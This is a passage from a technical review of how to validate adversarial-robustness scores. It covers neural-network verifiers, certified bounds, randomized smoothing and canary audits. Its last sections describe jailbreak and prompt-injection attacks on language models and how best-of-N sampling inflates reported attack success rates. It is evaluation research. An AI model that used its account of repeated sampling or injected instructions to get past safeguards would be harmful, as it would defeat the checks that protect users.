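These results also give a rare estimate of r(P,R), the correlation between a proxy and true robustness. Tjeng and colleagues tested five MNIST networks at ε = 0.1 and determined true robustness on enough images to order every pair of networks except one. Depending on the order of that pair, Spearman's ρ between PGD's ranking and the true ranking is either 0.9 or 1. PGD was a good proxy here, but five networks is a very small sample, and the 95% interval for ρ = 0.9 runs from 0.09 to 0.99. All five networks had also been trained for robustness, so the result can't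 show how well PGD ranks networks that mask their gradients.

### How large a network can exact methods handle?

The largest network that Tjeng and colleagues tested had 107,496 ReLUs. They showed that its adversarial error on CIFAR-10 was between 77.29% and 77.60% for perturbations of up to 8/255, which is precise enough for most purposes. But the network had been trained to be easy to verify, and it misclassified 73% of unaltered images.

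Newer solvers have gone further. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report how many problems each of 13 tools could settle, either with a proof or with a counterexample. These are the best results on four sets of problems:

| Problems | Parameters per network | Settled by the best tool |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 100% |
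| CIFAR-100 residual networks | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 80% |
| Tiny-ImageNet residual network | 3.6 million | 89% |
| Hard cases from networks trained for certification | not listed | 63% |

The tools had about two minutes for each aircraft problem, although problems of this type originally took up to several days. The team that proposed the CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet problems had removed the images that a simple method could verify, so the success rate over all images would be higher.

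The competition also includes VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but some of its 18 problems let the attacker change only a single pixel, so its inclusion does not mean that anyone can compute r* for networks of that size. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports on the previous round, which already used the CIFAR-100, Tiny-ImageNet and VGG-16 problems. The same tool, α,β-CROWN, won both years.

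A few undecided images can be enough to hide which of two networks is more robust. Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each of six networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The true robust accuracy must lie between the share of images proved robust and that share plus the timeouts:

| Data set and budget | Standard network | Wider network |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 66.0% to 72.6% | 60.3% to 74.6% |
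| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 35.5% to 36.8% | 34.6% to 35.9% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 1/255 | 27.8% to 30.2% | 28.4% to 32.4% |

The ranges overlap in all three rows, so these runs cannot tell a robustness score which network in each pair should rank higher.

Verifiers can also contain bugs. In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN gave one wrong answer and NeuralSAT, another leading tool, gave 94, including counterexamples it claimed but did not supply. A false proof is harder to catch than a false counterexample. The organisers therefore include 100 networks built from 3-SAT formulas, the construction that makes verification hard in theory. Half of the formulas have a solution, and the right answer for each network is known in advance. Four tools got all 100 right. Anyone using a verifier as the reference for a score should first check it on such problems, or compare the results of two independent verifiers.

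### The wrong question, answered exactly

Exact methods also work on decision trees. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (Zaro, 2026) tested four network intrusion detectors, two of which were tree ensembles. The random forest averages the outputs of 100 trees, and XGBoost adds up the outputs of 300 trees trained one after another. A tree compares features with fixed thresholds until it reaches an output, so a mixed-integer program can represent each comparison as a yes-or-no variable. A solver then searches for a permitted change that brings the ensemble's total below the alarm threshold. If no solution exists, the attack cannot evade the detector.

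Zaro let the attacker change 42 of the 82 features, such as the size and timing of the attacker's own packets. A budget of 0.2 allowed a typical feature to change by a factor of about 1.9. Within that budget, the exact search put detection between 99.8% and 99.9% for the random forest and at 100.0% for XGBoost. The random forest's figure is a range because the solver could not decide some cases.

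The search confirmed that the high scores under earlier attacks were not due to weak attacks. However, the exact worst-case detection rate for XGBoost was 0.3 percentage points higher than the 99.7% found under a heuristic attack, which is impossible on the same records under the same rules. The two calculations may have used different records or counted them differently, but a difference this small would not change the conclusion.

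Zaro originally planned to use altered versions of known attacks as a substitute for new ones, and included entirely unseen attacks only as a sanity check. For that check, Zaro retrained each detector without one family of attacks, such as port scans or password guessing, and tested it on that family. All detectors had a target false-positive rate of 1%.

| Detector | Lowest detection under attack, ε up to 0.2 | Average detection of unseen families |
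|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 99.7% | 76.2% |
| XGBoost | 99.7% | 40.2% |
| Convolutional network | 90.9% | 25.8% |
| Transformer | 94.6% | 22.8% |

The two tree ensembles were equally robust to altered attacks, but one detected nearly twice as many unseen attacks as the other. Across the four detectors, the rank correlation between the two measures was 0.60 (p = 0.21), and it came entirely from the difference between trees and neural networks. On a second data set, three of the detectors again had lower detection rates for unseen families, by 17 to 68 percentage points.

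This is probably because an altered attack stays close to the original, while a new family can look completely different. The trees may also rely heavily on features that the attacker cannot change, such as the victim's replies, although Zaro did not test this. Even a robustness score that matched the exact results would be a poor guide to how well the trees detect new attack families.

The exact search also depends on how well its rules describe real traffic. At least 74% of the altered records in the main tests broke basic arithmetic relations between features, such as bytes per second being total bytes divided by duration. Enforcing those relations in the heuristic attacks barely changed the results, but even a record that satisfies them may not correspond to packets that someone could send.

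### Planted counterexamples

When a network is too large to solve exactly, researchers can plant an adversarial example in it. Zimmermann and colleagues did this by training a new last layer, and used the planted examples to test attacks. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) uses planted examples that are made hard for attacks to find, to catch verifiers that produce false proofs.

For each chosen image, they picked a random point within the budget and trained the network to misclassify that point by only a small margin, since a large margin would make it easier to find. They also used adversarial training to make the network robust elsewhere, and discarded any case where a stronger attack could still find a counterexample. This left 206 hidden counterexamples in 26 networks, which exposed bugs in three well-known verifiers, including α,β-CROWN.

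These cases would also make a good test for robustness scores, because a score can be checked against them without relying on an attack. In the 2026 competition, a simple tool that searched with PGD found no counterexamples in a set of 60 problems of this kind, while α,β-CROWN found 45. A score that agreed with PGD would wrongly rate all those inputs as robust. The planted distance is only an upper limit on r*, because a closer counterexample may exist.

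### Canaries

Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, plant wrong labels instead. They borrow the word "canary" from privacy research, where it means a training example inserted to see what a model memorises. Their procedure first trains a reference network and calculates, for every training image,

s(x) = m(x) − ε × (sum of the absolute values of the gradient of m)

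where m is the logit of the correct class minus that of the runner-up. This is the linear formula again, applied to a local approximation of the network. The score is negative when the estimated ℓ∞ distance to the boundary is less than ε.

In the main experiment, Jung and Szyller took the 500 CIFAR-10 images with the lowest scores, 1% of the training set, and changed each label to the runner-up class. They then adversarially trained a new network, which learned the wrong label for 67.4% of these canaries. For each canary whose wrong label the network learned, they used PGD to search for a change to the image of at most 8/255 that would restore the original label.

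PGD succeeded on 91.10% of them, but the ordinary attack success rate on correctly classified test images was only 36.82%. The average change that restored a label was 3.87/255, less than half the budget. Jung and Szyller conclude that standard tests can miss a network's weakest points.

The high recovery rate may be partly built in, because the auditors chose canaries that seemed close to the decision boundary. Their control experiment supports this. They matched each canary with an unchanged training image of the same class and a similar score. The network misclassified 23.8% of these controls as the runner-up class, and PGD restored the correct label for 99.16% of those, with an average change of only 2.82/255. Planting a wrong label therefore did not make recovery easier. It mainly gave the auditors more cases to test, since the network predicted the runner-up class for 67.4% of canaries.

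Choosing canaries at random does not fully answer the objection, because the audit counts only canaries whose wrong labels the network learned, and those images may well have been near a boundary already. The network learned only 3% of the random wrong labels (15 images) and 13.4% of the runner-up labels (67 images). Recovery among these learned canaries was still 80% and 85%, respectively.

Recovery also depends on how firmly the network has memorised the wrong label. In a separate experiment, showing the canaries ten times as often during training raised the share that the network learned from 25% to 60%, but recovery fell from 66% to 36%. Networks trained with TRADES learned 98% of the canaries and had a recovery rate of 64%, although their robust accuracy was close to that of the adversarially trained network. A low recovery rate could therefore be due to strong memorisation rather than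 strong robustness.

The 36.82% and 91.10% figures come from different images, and the canary attack moves the network from a wrong answer back to the right one, so the gap between them does not measure how far the standard test overstated robustness. Canaries are useful for finding weak spots, but they do not supply a true value of r*, because PGD gives only an upper bound on the distance to the original label. With matched controls, an author could still use them to check whether a score rates the learned canaries as less robust than ordinary images.

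### Does agreement carry over to large models?

Carlini and colleagues argue that a defence that fails on large problems would probably fail on small ones too, so a proof that it works on a small network should increase confidence in it. They acknowledge that this is not a guarantee. Size can matter, because adversarial training works best in networks with enough capacity. The type of network can matter too, since many correlations in the coverage study by Dong and colleagues changed sign between families of networks.

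A score's failures on simple models can predict its behavior on large networks more reliably than its successes, if the cause of the failure is understood. For example, multiplying a linear classifier's outputs by 10 leaves every prediction unchanged, so a score that changes is at fault. It will usually have the same fault on a large network, where the multiplication also leaves every prediction unchanged. There is no similar reason to expect a high correlation with true robustness on small networks to hold on large ones.

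Size alone is not the obstacle, since it is easy to build a huge network with a known r*. Two ReLUs can pass any number through unchanged, because

ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z

A stack of such layers, followed by w·x + b, is a linear classifier however many layers it has, so the linear formula gives its exact r*. A score that fails on this network is faulty, but a pass adds little evidence because the network behaves nothing like one trained on photographs. It is hard to find typical networks for which a solver can compute r* exactly. The networks solvers handle best are often trained to be verifiable, which can also make them unusually easy to score accurately.

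A partial remedy is to test the score on networks of several sizes and see whether its agreement with the exact answers falls as the networks grow. A steady correlation up to the largest network that can be solved exactly would be better evidence than one good result on tiny networks, but applying the score to larger networks would still be an extrapolation.

Authors can also test a score on images whose robustness a verifier can determine in a larger network. For the wider CIFAR-10 network at 2/255, Kaulen's results imply that, of the correctly classified images, about 6,028 are proved robust, 1,076 can be misclassified under attack and 1,433 remain undecided. A good score should separate the first two groups. But the undecided images outnumber the vulnerable ones and are probably among the hardest to judge. Authors who leave them out should report how many there were and how the result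 would change if all of them were robust or all were vulnerable.

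## What can certified bounds replace, and what can they not?

When an exact solver runs out of time, a calculation that needs less compute can often still prove a certified radius, which is a lower bound on r*. As a check on a robustness score, a certified radius has an advantage over an attack result because no future attack can overturn a correct proof. However, it may be far below r*, and the gap varies from network to network.

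### Bounds carried through a network

The simplest method, interval bound propagation, starts with the range of each input and works out, layer by layer, a range that must contain each neuron's output. Suppose a network has one input x and two hidden neurons,

h₁ = ReLU(x)

h₂ = ReLU(x + 1)

and the correct class leads its rival by the margin

m = 3 + h₁ − 2h₂

The answer is correct as long as the margin m is positive. The test input is x = 0, where m is 1. With a budget of 0.8, x can be anywhere from −0.8 to 0.8, so h₁ lies between 0 and 0.8 and h₂ between 0.2 and 1.8. The smallest margin these ranges allow is 3 + 0 − 2 × 1.8 = −0.6, so the method cannot certify the input.

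But that combination can never happen, because h₁ is 0 only if x is 0 or less, and h₂ is 1.8 only if x is 0.8. The true minimum is 0.2. For any budget ε up to 1, interval propagation gives a lower bound of 1 − 2ε on the margin, while the true minimum is 1 − ε. Interval propagation therefore certifies a radius of 0.5, although r* is 1.

CROWN, the method that α,β-CROWN is built on, does better by bounding each neuron with straight lines that depend on the input. Here h₂ equals x + 1 over the whole range. h₁ may be on or off, but it is never below the line sx, for any slope s between 0 and 1. Therefore

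m ≥ 3 + sx − 2(x + 1) = 1 − (2 − s)x

The right-hand side is smallest at x = 0.8. A slope of 0 gives −0.6 again, but a slope of 1 gives 0.2, the exact answer. A refinement called α-CROWN searches for the slopes that give the best bound.

In larger networks, even the best slopes may not be enough for a proof. Branch and bound then picks an uncertain neuron and treats "on" and "off" as separate cases. In the example, if x is 0 or less, h₁ is 0 and m = 1 − 2x, which is at least 1. If x is 0 or more, h₁ is x and m = 1 − x, which is at least 0.2. Both cases are safe, so the proof is complete. A verifier keeps splitting until it has proved every case, found a counterexample or run out of time.

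Results from the 2026 verification competition show how much splitting adds. The entrant SuperSimple was a deliberately basic tool that ran PGD, then CROWN and α-CROWN, and never split a case. Ladner and colleagues report that it proved 120 properties of malware classifiers, while α,β-CROWN proved 121. On the aircraft networks, SuperSimple proved 54 and α,β-CROWN proved 139. On the hard cases from networks trained for certification, SuperSimple proved none and α,β-CROWN proved 27.

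### Randomized smoothing

Bound propagation has to follow every layer of a network, but randomized smoothing needs only the network's outputs, so it works on networks of any size. It turns a base classifier f into a new classifier g, which adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of an input and returns the class that f assigns to them most often.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that if f gives the top class with probability at least p under this noise, and p is above 1/2, then no change with an ℓ2 norm below

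R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter g's answer. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, because 90% of a normal distribution lies below 1.28 standard deviations above the mean. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, R is 0.25 × 1.28, or about 0.32.

The proof asks which f would suffer most from a given change δ. The answer is a linear classifier with its boundary at right angles to δ. For that classifier, the change lowers the probability of the top class from p to

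Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ)

which stays above 1/2 as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σ·Φ⁻¹(p). Any other f with the same p does at least as well. Nobody can prove a larger radius from p alone, but a particular smoothed network may be much more robust than R suggests.

For a neural network, p has to be estimated by sampling. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the top class and another 100,000 to calculate a lower confidence bound on its probability, with an error rate of 0.001. They used this bound as p. If f gives the top class for 90,000 of the 100,000 copies, the bound is about 0.897 and R is about 0.316. If the bound is 1/2 or less, the procedure gives no certificate.

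Sampling also puts a ceiling on R. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same class, the lower bound on p is only

0.001^(1/100,000) ≈ 0.99993

and R is 0.25 × 3.81, or about 0.95. This ceiling applies even to a classifier that always gives the same answer, which no change can fool. Ten times as many samples would raise it only to about 1.09. Inputs that reach the ceiling all get the same radius, so the certificates cannot show whether a score ranks them correctly.

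### Testing a score against bounds

Some scores are presented as lower bounds on r*. A single adversarial example inside the stated distance refutes such a score, however well it correlates with other measures. (CLEVER is only an estimated bound, so an example like this shows that the estimate was too high but doesn't violate a guarantee.) A certificate can show that a score is too low, for example when the score puts r* at 0.2 and a verifier proves that no adversarial example exists within 0.3.

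Smoothing certificates need a more lenient test because each has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong. On average, up to ten in 10,000 could be wrong, so one counterexample would not discredit the method.

Jung and Szyller used their canaries to look for counterexamples to both kinds of certificate. They tried to restore the original labels of about 2,500 of these mislabelled images and never succeeded inside a positive certified radius. The failed attacks are only weak evidence that the certificates are correct, but if the certification code had a serious bug, some attacks might well have succeeded.

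For a whole model, certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model gets right and that have a certificate at the chosen budget. Together with an attack, it brackets the truth:

certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack

All three must refer to the same model, inputs, norm and budget. The width of the bracket is the share of inputs that the verifier could not prove robust and the attack could not break.

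These brackets can settle some rankings. Take three imaginary models:

| Model | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.60 |

A's robust accuracy is at most 0.45 and B's is at least 0.50, so B is more robust than A, whatever attacks people invent later. C could be more or less robust than either, because its range overlaps A's between 0.40 and 0.45 and B's between 0.50 and 0.60. Only the comparison between A and B is a fair test of a new score, and a score that ranked models at random would get it right half the time.

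The brackets also limit the possible values of a rank correlation. From least to most robust, the true order could be A, C, B or C, A, B or A, B, C. If a score gives the order A, C, B, its Spearman's ρ with the true order is 1 in the first case and 0.5 in the other two. Reporting a range from 0.5 to 1 is more honest than reporting the single value given by the attack results.

Comparing more models gives more pairs on which to test the score. For the five MNIST networks that Tjeng and colleagues compared, the bounds showed which network was more robust in nine of the ten pairs. But models whose brackets don't overlap tend to be far apart in robustness, so a score can rank all of these pairs correctly and still fail to distinguish similar models. Authors should therefore report the share of pairs whose brackets don't overlap, as well as the share of those that the score ranked correctly.

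### Which models have narrow brackets?

Brackets are narrow for very weak networks. A strong attack at the usual budget fools an undefended CIFAR-10 network on almost every image, so the network's robust accuracy must be close to 0. Brackets are also fairly narrow for networks trained to be certifiable. For one such network at 8/255, robust accuracy was bracketed between 35.5% and 36.8%. These two brackets don't overlap, which proves that this network is more robust than the undefended one.

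Brackets are wide for adversarially trained networks. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, note that these networks resist attacks far better than ordinary ones but do not yield certifiable guarantees. RobustBench lists a large WideResNet with 64.58% accuracy under attack at 8/255. If verifiers can certify almost none of its images, its bracket runs from about 0% to 65% and contains the certifiable network's entire bracket. The WideResNet is probably more robust, but nobody can prove it. The same problem affects most comparisons among the leading networks on RobustBench, and these are the networks it is most important for a new score to rank correctly.

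The difference comes from what each kind of training minimises. Adversarial training uses the error at the worst point that an attack finds, which underestimates the true worst case. Certified training uses an error calculated from interval bounds, which overestimates it. A method called MTL-IBP mixes the two:

loss = w × (loss from interval bounds) + (1 − w) × (loss under attack)

A larger w generally makes the network easier to certify but less accurate on unaltered images. Jung and Szyller compared adversarial training with CROWN-IBP, a form of certified training, using the same architecture (ResNet-18) on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Adversarial training gave 84.22% clean accuracy and 49.43% robust accuracy, while CROWN-IBP gave 35.94% and 25.82%.

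Making a network certifiable reduces its accuracy much less at small perturbation budgets. One of the competition's CIFAR-10 networks, trained for a budget of 2/255, has 83.54% clean accuracy and 66.04% certified accuracy. The version trained for 8/255 has 57.19% clean accuracy and 35.49% certified accuracy.

Published certified accuracies also depend on how well researchers tuned the training. Kaulen and colleagues searched many training settings at once, and for most methods they found settings that beat the published results on both clean and certified accuracy. Recent progress looked smaller once they tuned the older methods properly. No method was best in every case. SABR, which applies interval bounds to a smaller region around a point found by an attack, generally did better at high clean accuracy, while MTL-IBP gave stronger guarantees.

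### The largest certified models

A third kind of certificate has recently reached much larger models. Like CLEVER, it divides the margin by K, an upper limit on how fast the margin can change, but here K is proven instead of estimated. The usual way to find K is to multiply the limits for the separate layers. In the two-neuron example, the layers' ℓ2 limits are √2 and √5, so K is 3.16. The margin is 1, which gives a radius of 0.32, even smaller than the 0.5 from intervals. In a deep network with ordinary training, K can be so large that the radius is too small to be useful.

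*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) avoids this by building networks from orthogonal matrices, which preserve ℓ2 lengths, and ensuring that no other step can stretch distances, so K stays at 1 however many layers there are. Its ImageNet models have 1 to 2 billion parameters, while most earlier systems of this type had at most 32 million. The paper reports gains of up to 8% in certified accuracy over earlier models of this type at an ℓ2 budget of 1. The guarantees require no sampling and little compute. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) describes this family of methods as the undisputed leader for CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

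This success does not extend to existing large models, because the network must be designed for the guarantee from the start. Smoothing can use an existing architecture, but the base network usually needs training on noisy images, and certification is slow. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds per ImageNet image for a ResNet-50, so they certified only 500 images. They reported 67% clean accuracy and 49% certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. With 500 images, the 95% confidence interval for the certified accuracy is about 45% to 53%, so comparisons between models on new images would have to allow for this sampling error.

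General-purpose verifiers are improving as well. In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. Vibecheck, built in two months with the AI coding agent Claude Code, came second with 3,108 and gave no wrong answers. It is now a strong option for checking α,β-CROWN's results with a separate program.

Transformers, the type of network behind most current language models, remain difficult to certify. The competition's two vision transformers had fewer than 80,000 parameters each, and at a perturbation budget of 1/255, α,β-CROWN proved robustness for only 123 of their 200 images.

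### Robust, or just easy to certify?

An author might skip the brackets and simply correlate a new score with certified radii. But this treats the certificate as another proxy, and the certificate's error depends on the network. Compare the two-neuron network with a simpler one, both at x = 0:

| Margin | r* | Radius certified by intervals |
|---|---|---|
| 3 + ReLU(x) − 2ReLU(x + 1) | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 − ReLU(x) | 0.8 | 0.8 |

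The simpler network is less robust but has the larger certified radius. A perfect robustness score would rank the two networks in the opposite order from their certified radii, while a score that measured only simplicity would rank them in the same order.

The same thing can happen with trained networks. A program called ReluSplitter rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but is harder to verify. It does this by replacing neurons that are always on or always off with neurons that can switch. For example, if z is always between 1 and 3, then ReLU(z) is the same as

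ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z) + 2

but each of the new units can be on or off. The rewriting leaves r* unchanged, because every input still gets the same output. A verifier that gives up on the rewritten network would nevertheless report a lower certified accuracy.

Certified accuracy also depends on the verifier. The 2026 competition included 120 problems made from original and rewritten networks, and 96 of the properties were true. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved all 96. The other tools that proved any of them proved between 9 and 90. Every tool was tested on the same networks, so the differences came from the tools and their settings.

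An author can calculate the correlation between the score and the certified bounds with both a basic verifier and a strong one. If the correlation is high with interval bounds but falls when branch and bound tightens them, the score probably tracks how easy the networks are to certify. Comparing only networks with the same architecture and training method also helps, although it leaves fewer models.

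### The smoothed model is a different model

A smoothing certificate applies to the smoothed classifier g, not to the original network f. Suppose f takes one input and is correct everywhere except in a strip 0.001 wide that begins 0.01 from the test point, so its r* is 0.01. Noise with σ = 0.25 lands in the strip only about 0.16% of the time, so p is 0.9984 and the certified radius for g is about 0.74. A score of 0.01 for f would be exactly correct, even though the certificate seems to contradict it.

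Smoothing radii therefore cannot provide the lower end of a bracket for f. Bracketing g requires attacking g itself, and a score tested against the certificates should also describe g. Even then, R does not cover a weakness in the practical version of g, which returns no prediction when no class is clearly ahead. Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker inside the certified radius can exploit this by pushing two classes close to a tie.

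A score based on random noise would have an unfair advantage in such a test. For a given σ, R depends only on how often f predicts the top class under Gaussian noise. A score that measured this frequency would match the certified radii almost perfectly, even if it were uninformative about f's worst-case robustness. NCCR might therefore correlate well with smoothing radii, because it measures how far neuron outputs move under random noise.

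A ranking of models by certified accuracy may also change with the noise level σ and the radius. In the ImageNet results, σ = 0.25 gave the highest certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5, but σ = 0.5 was better at 1 and 2, and σ = 1 was better at 3. More noise allows larger certified radii but makes the images harder to classify.

### Other changes and other inputs

A certificate covers only the kind of change named in its proof. As *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) explains, ordinary Gaussian smoothing certifies an ℓ2 ball. It gives only a weak guarantee in ℓ∞, because many small pixel changes add up to a large ℓ2 distance. With d colour values, an ℓ2 radius of R guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only R/√d. An ℓ2 radius of 0.5 therefore becomes about 2.3/255 for a CIFAR-10 image and about 0.33/255, a third of one colour step, for an ImageNet image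 of 224 by 224 pixels.

Verifiers can handle some other kinds of change, but often only tiny ones. One set of problems in the 2026 competition concerns indoor scenes viewed by a moving camera. α,β-CROWN proved 93 of the set's 100 properties, but the camera movements were as small as a hundredth of a millimetre. Those proofs could not validate a score meant to predict how well a robot's vision works during ordinary movement.

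A certificate for one image does not guarantee anything about the next image. Izza and Marques-Silva use their point about decision boundaries to object to Cohen and colleagues' definition of a certifiably robust classifier as one that allows a guarantee around "any input". They assume a guarantee of fixed size, but the definition lets the size vary with the input. Their practical point is still sound, because researchers certify a sample of inputs and then describe the model as robust.

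Certified radii can be much smaller away from the usual test images. In Jung and Szyller's smoothed network, the average certified radius was 0.449 on ordinary images but only 0.061 on the canaries. For the network trained with CROWN-IBP, the averages were 0.046 and 0.009. The gap is unsurprising given how Jung and Szyller chose the canaries, but it can't be seen in the standard certified averages.

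### When the proof itself is wrong

The proof behind a certificate usually assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round their results. Jung and Szyller cite work by Jia and Rinard showing that rounding errors can invalidate a certificate and that an attacker can exploit those errors. The risk is greatest close to a decision boundary, where a tiny error can change the answer.

The verification competition changed its rules in 2026 because of this problem. It used to accept counterexamples that broke the limits very slightly, so two tools could both be counted as correct when one had proved a property and the other had submitted a counterexample to it. Now the altered input has to stay exactly within the limits. If the network's output violates the property only when the organisers allow an error of 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but its example cannot overturn another tool's proof.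 Anyone testing a claimed lower bound should be just as strict, because an adversarial example at a distance of 0.2000001 does not refute a claimed radius of 0.2.

Bugs are harder to detect than rounding errors. The tool ACT came tenth in the competition's main track, and the organisers penalised ten of its answers. Yet it reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer problems, 77 more than α,β-CROWN, and received full marks on these because nobody produced a counterexample. But the problems' designers had already removed images on which PGD succeeded, so they warn that this set may not reveal faulty verifiers. ACT may have found a better method for transformers, or some of its proofs may be wrong. Ladner and colleagues hope that future competitions will require every tool to supply a proof that others can check.

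## How can a robustness score for language models be validated?

Certificates and exact distances depend on measuring the size of a change to the input, and researchers have no agreed way to do this for text. The two main attacks on language models are jailbreaks and prompt injections. In a jailbreak, a user words a request so that the model answers something it would normally refuse. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page, to turn it away from its user's task. The usual proxy for robustness to both is attack success rate (ASR). ASR depends on which attacks researchers try, since an attacker can write almost anything, how they handle a model that may answer the same prompt differently each time, and how they judge whether an answer counts as a success.

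### No agreed distance between texts

The number of changed words can be a misleading measure of distance, because changing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. *Evaluating the Validity of Word-level Adversarial Attacks with Large Language Models* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a film review in which an attack replaces "best" with "worst". A classifier that then changes its answer from positive to negative is right, but the change still counts as a successful attack.

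People checked five older attacks that replace words in texts given to classifiers. The last column includes only successes in which the altered text kept its original meaning.

| Attack | Apparent ASR | ASR after human check |
|---|---|---|
| BAE | 99.6% | 11.7% |
| TextFooler | 98.8% | 17.8% |
| F-Alzantot | 94.3% | 28.8% |
| PWWS | 87.6% | 29.0% |
| A2T | 80.1% | 45.2% |

The human check exactly reversed the ranking of the attacks. Automatic similarity measures had not detected the problem. One of them, BERTScore, gave every attack an average similarity above 94%.

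Jailbreaks often don't try to stay close to the original wording at all. This limits what theory can say about them, as Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, a doctoral thesis, shows. Let R_class be the share of inputs on which no change within a distance ε alters the model's decision, and let V be the ASR that a fixed set of attacks would have on an unlimited number of inputs. If the model never gives a bad output on unaltered inputs, and every attack stays within ε, then

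V ≤ 1 − R_class

because every successful attack is a change within ε that altered the decision. So 1 − V is an upper bound on R_class, as with attacks on images. Jailbreaks and prompt injections usually go far beyond any small ε, and the proof doesn't cover them. Maloyan calls the choice of a suitable distance for text an unsolved problem.

### What ASR estimates

For language models, researchers usually calculate

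ASR(K) = (number of requests with at least one success in K tries) / n

where n is the number of requests. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat this as an estimate of a probability, which is defined only once researchers have specified the kind of requests, the rule for success and the conditions of the attack. Two ASRs are comparable if the probabilities behind them are comparable and each test measures its own probability accurately.

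Maloyan likewise warns against reading 1 − ASR as an "absolute characteristic of model robustness", because new attacks or a different protocol can change it substantially. For example, the thesis tested prompt injections against language models that grade other models' answers, and GPT-4's ASR ranged from 28.6% to 45.7% across four attacks. A directly injected command succeeded about equally often against Gemma-3-27B (57.5%) and Llama-3.2-3B (60.1%), but an attack based on misleading context succeeded on 67.7% of tries against Gemma and 47.8% against Llama.

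Maloyan also proposes a stability score that needs no attack. It compares the probabilities that the model gives to each possible next word or word fragment, first for a prompt and then for a slightly edited version. The difference at each step is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and at most ln 2. If D is the average over the steps, then

R_stab = average over prompts of (1 − largest D / ln 2)

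where the largest D is over all edits within ε. In a trial on GPT-4o-mini, with 20 prompts and five harmless edits of each, R_stab was 0.115. Only 5% of the edits left the answer exactly the same, so even harmless changes of wording lower the score a great deal.

Maloyan leaves the correlation between R_stab and 1 − ASR to future work, so there is no evidence yet that the score tracks resistance to attacks. It may not, because a model that answered every harmful request in the same words would get a perfect R_stab of 1.

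### More tries, higher ASR

Suppose each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. Then

P(at least one success in K tries) = 1 − (1 − p)^K

If each attempt at an attack has a 5% chance of success, 20 independent attempts have about a 64% chance of at least one success. Two studies could therefore report attack success rates (ASRs) of 5% and 64% for the same model under the same attack, because one allowed a single attempt and the other allowed 20.

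It is tempting to use the formula to convert one figure into the other, but this works only if every request has the same p. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) instead treats p as unknown and describes it with a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. These three imaginary cases all have an average p of 5%:

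| How p varies between requests | ASR with 1 try | ASR with 20 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Every request has p = 5% | 5% | 64% |
| p follows a beta distribution with parameters 1 and 19 | 5% | 51% |
| One request in 20 always succeeds, the others never | 5% | 5% |

Chouldechova and colleagues saw this effect in Llama 2 models. They sampled 49 answers to each of 100 harmful requests at each of 49 output settings. The ASR for one try stayed near 20% at most settings, but the ASR for 49 tries rose as the settings made the answers more random. The added randomness gave a small chance of success to many requests that had almost none before.

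They also found published comparisons that allowed the attacks very different numbers of answers. Huang, Gupta and colleagues reported an attack success rate (ASR) of 89% for their own method, which varies the output settings, and 31% for a rival that searches with gradients. Their method got 392 answers per request and succeeded if any one of them did, while the rival got only one. With 392 tries, a 1% chance of success per answer is enough for an ASR of 98%.

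A fair baseline is to repeat the plain request as many times as the attack is allowed to try. Chouldechova and colleagues did this 50 times for each of 160 requests, using highly random sampling, and Llama 2 7B gave at least one answer that counted as a success for 83% of the requests. In an earlier study by Chu and colleagues, the best of 17 jailbreaks reached 88% on the same model. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but much of that jailbreak's apparent effectiveness could have come from the extra tries.

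Limits can also change which attack looks stronger. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested two attacks on Vicuna-7B. One repeatedly rewrites the request and could use up to 25 answers, while the other places the request in a fictional story and had one answer. The rewriting attack led by 64% to 32%. When both had at most five answers, the fictional one led by 66% to 16%. (The rewriting attack also went from five starting points to one, so the number of tries may not explain the whole reversal.)

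In another experiment, Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B without any attack. None succeeded with one try each, but with 100 tries each, half succeeded at least once, according to the judge that counted the fewest successes. If every request had the same probability p of succeeding on each try, a p of 0.7% would be enough to produce that result, and if each of the 50 requests were tried only once, there would be no successes about 71% of the time.

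### Who decides what counts as a success?

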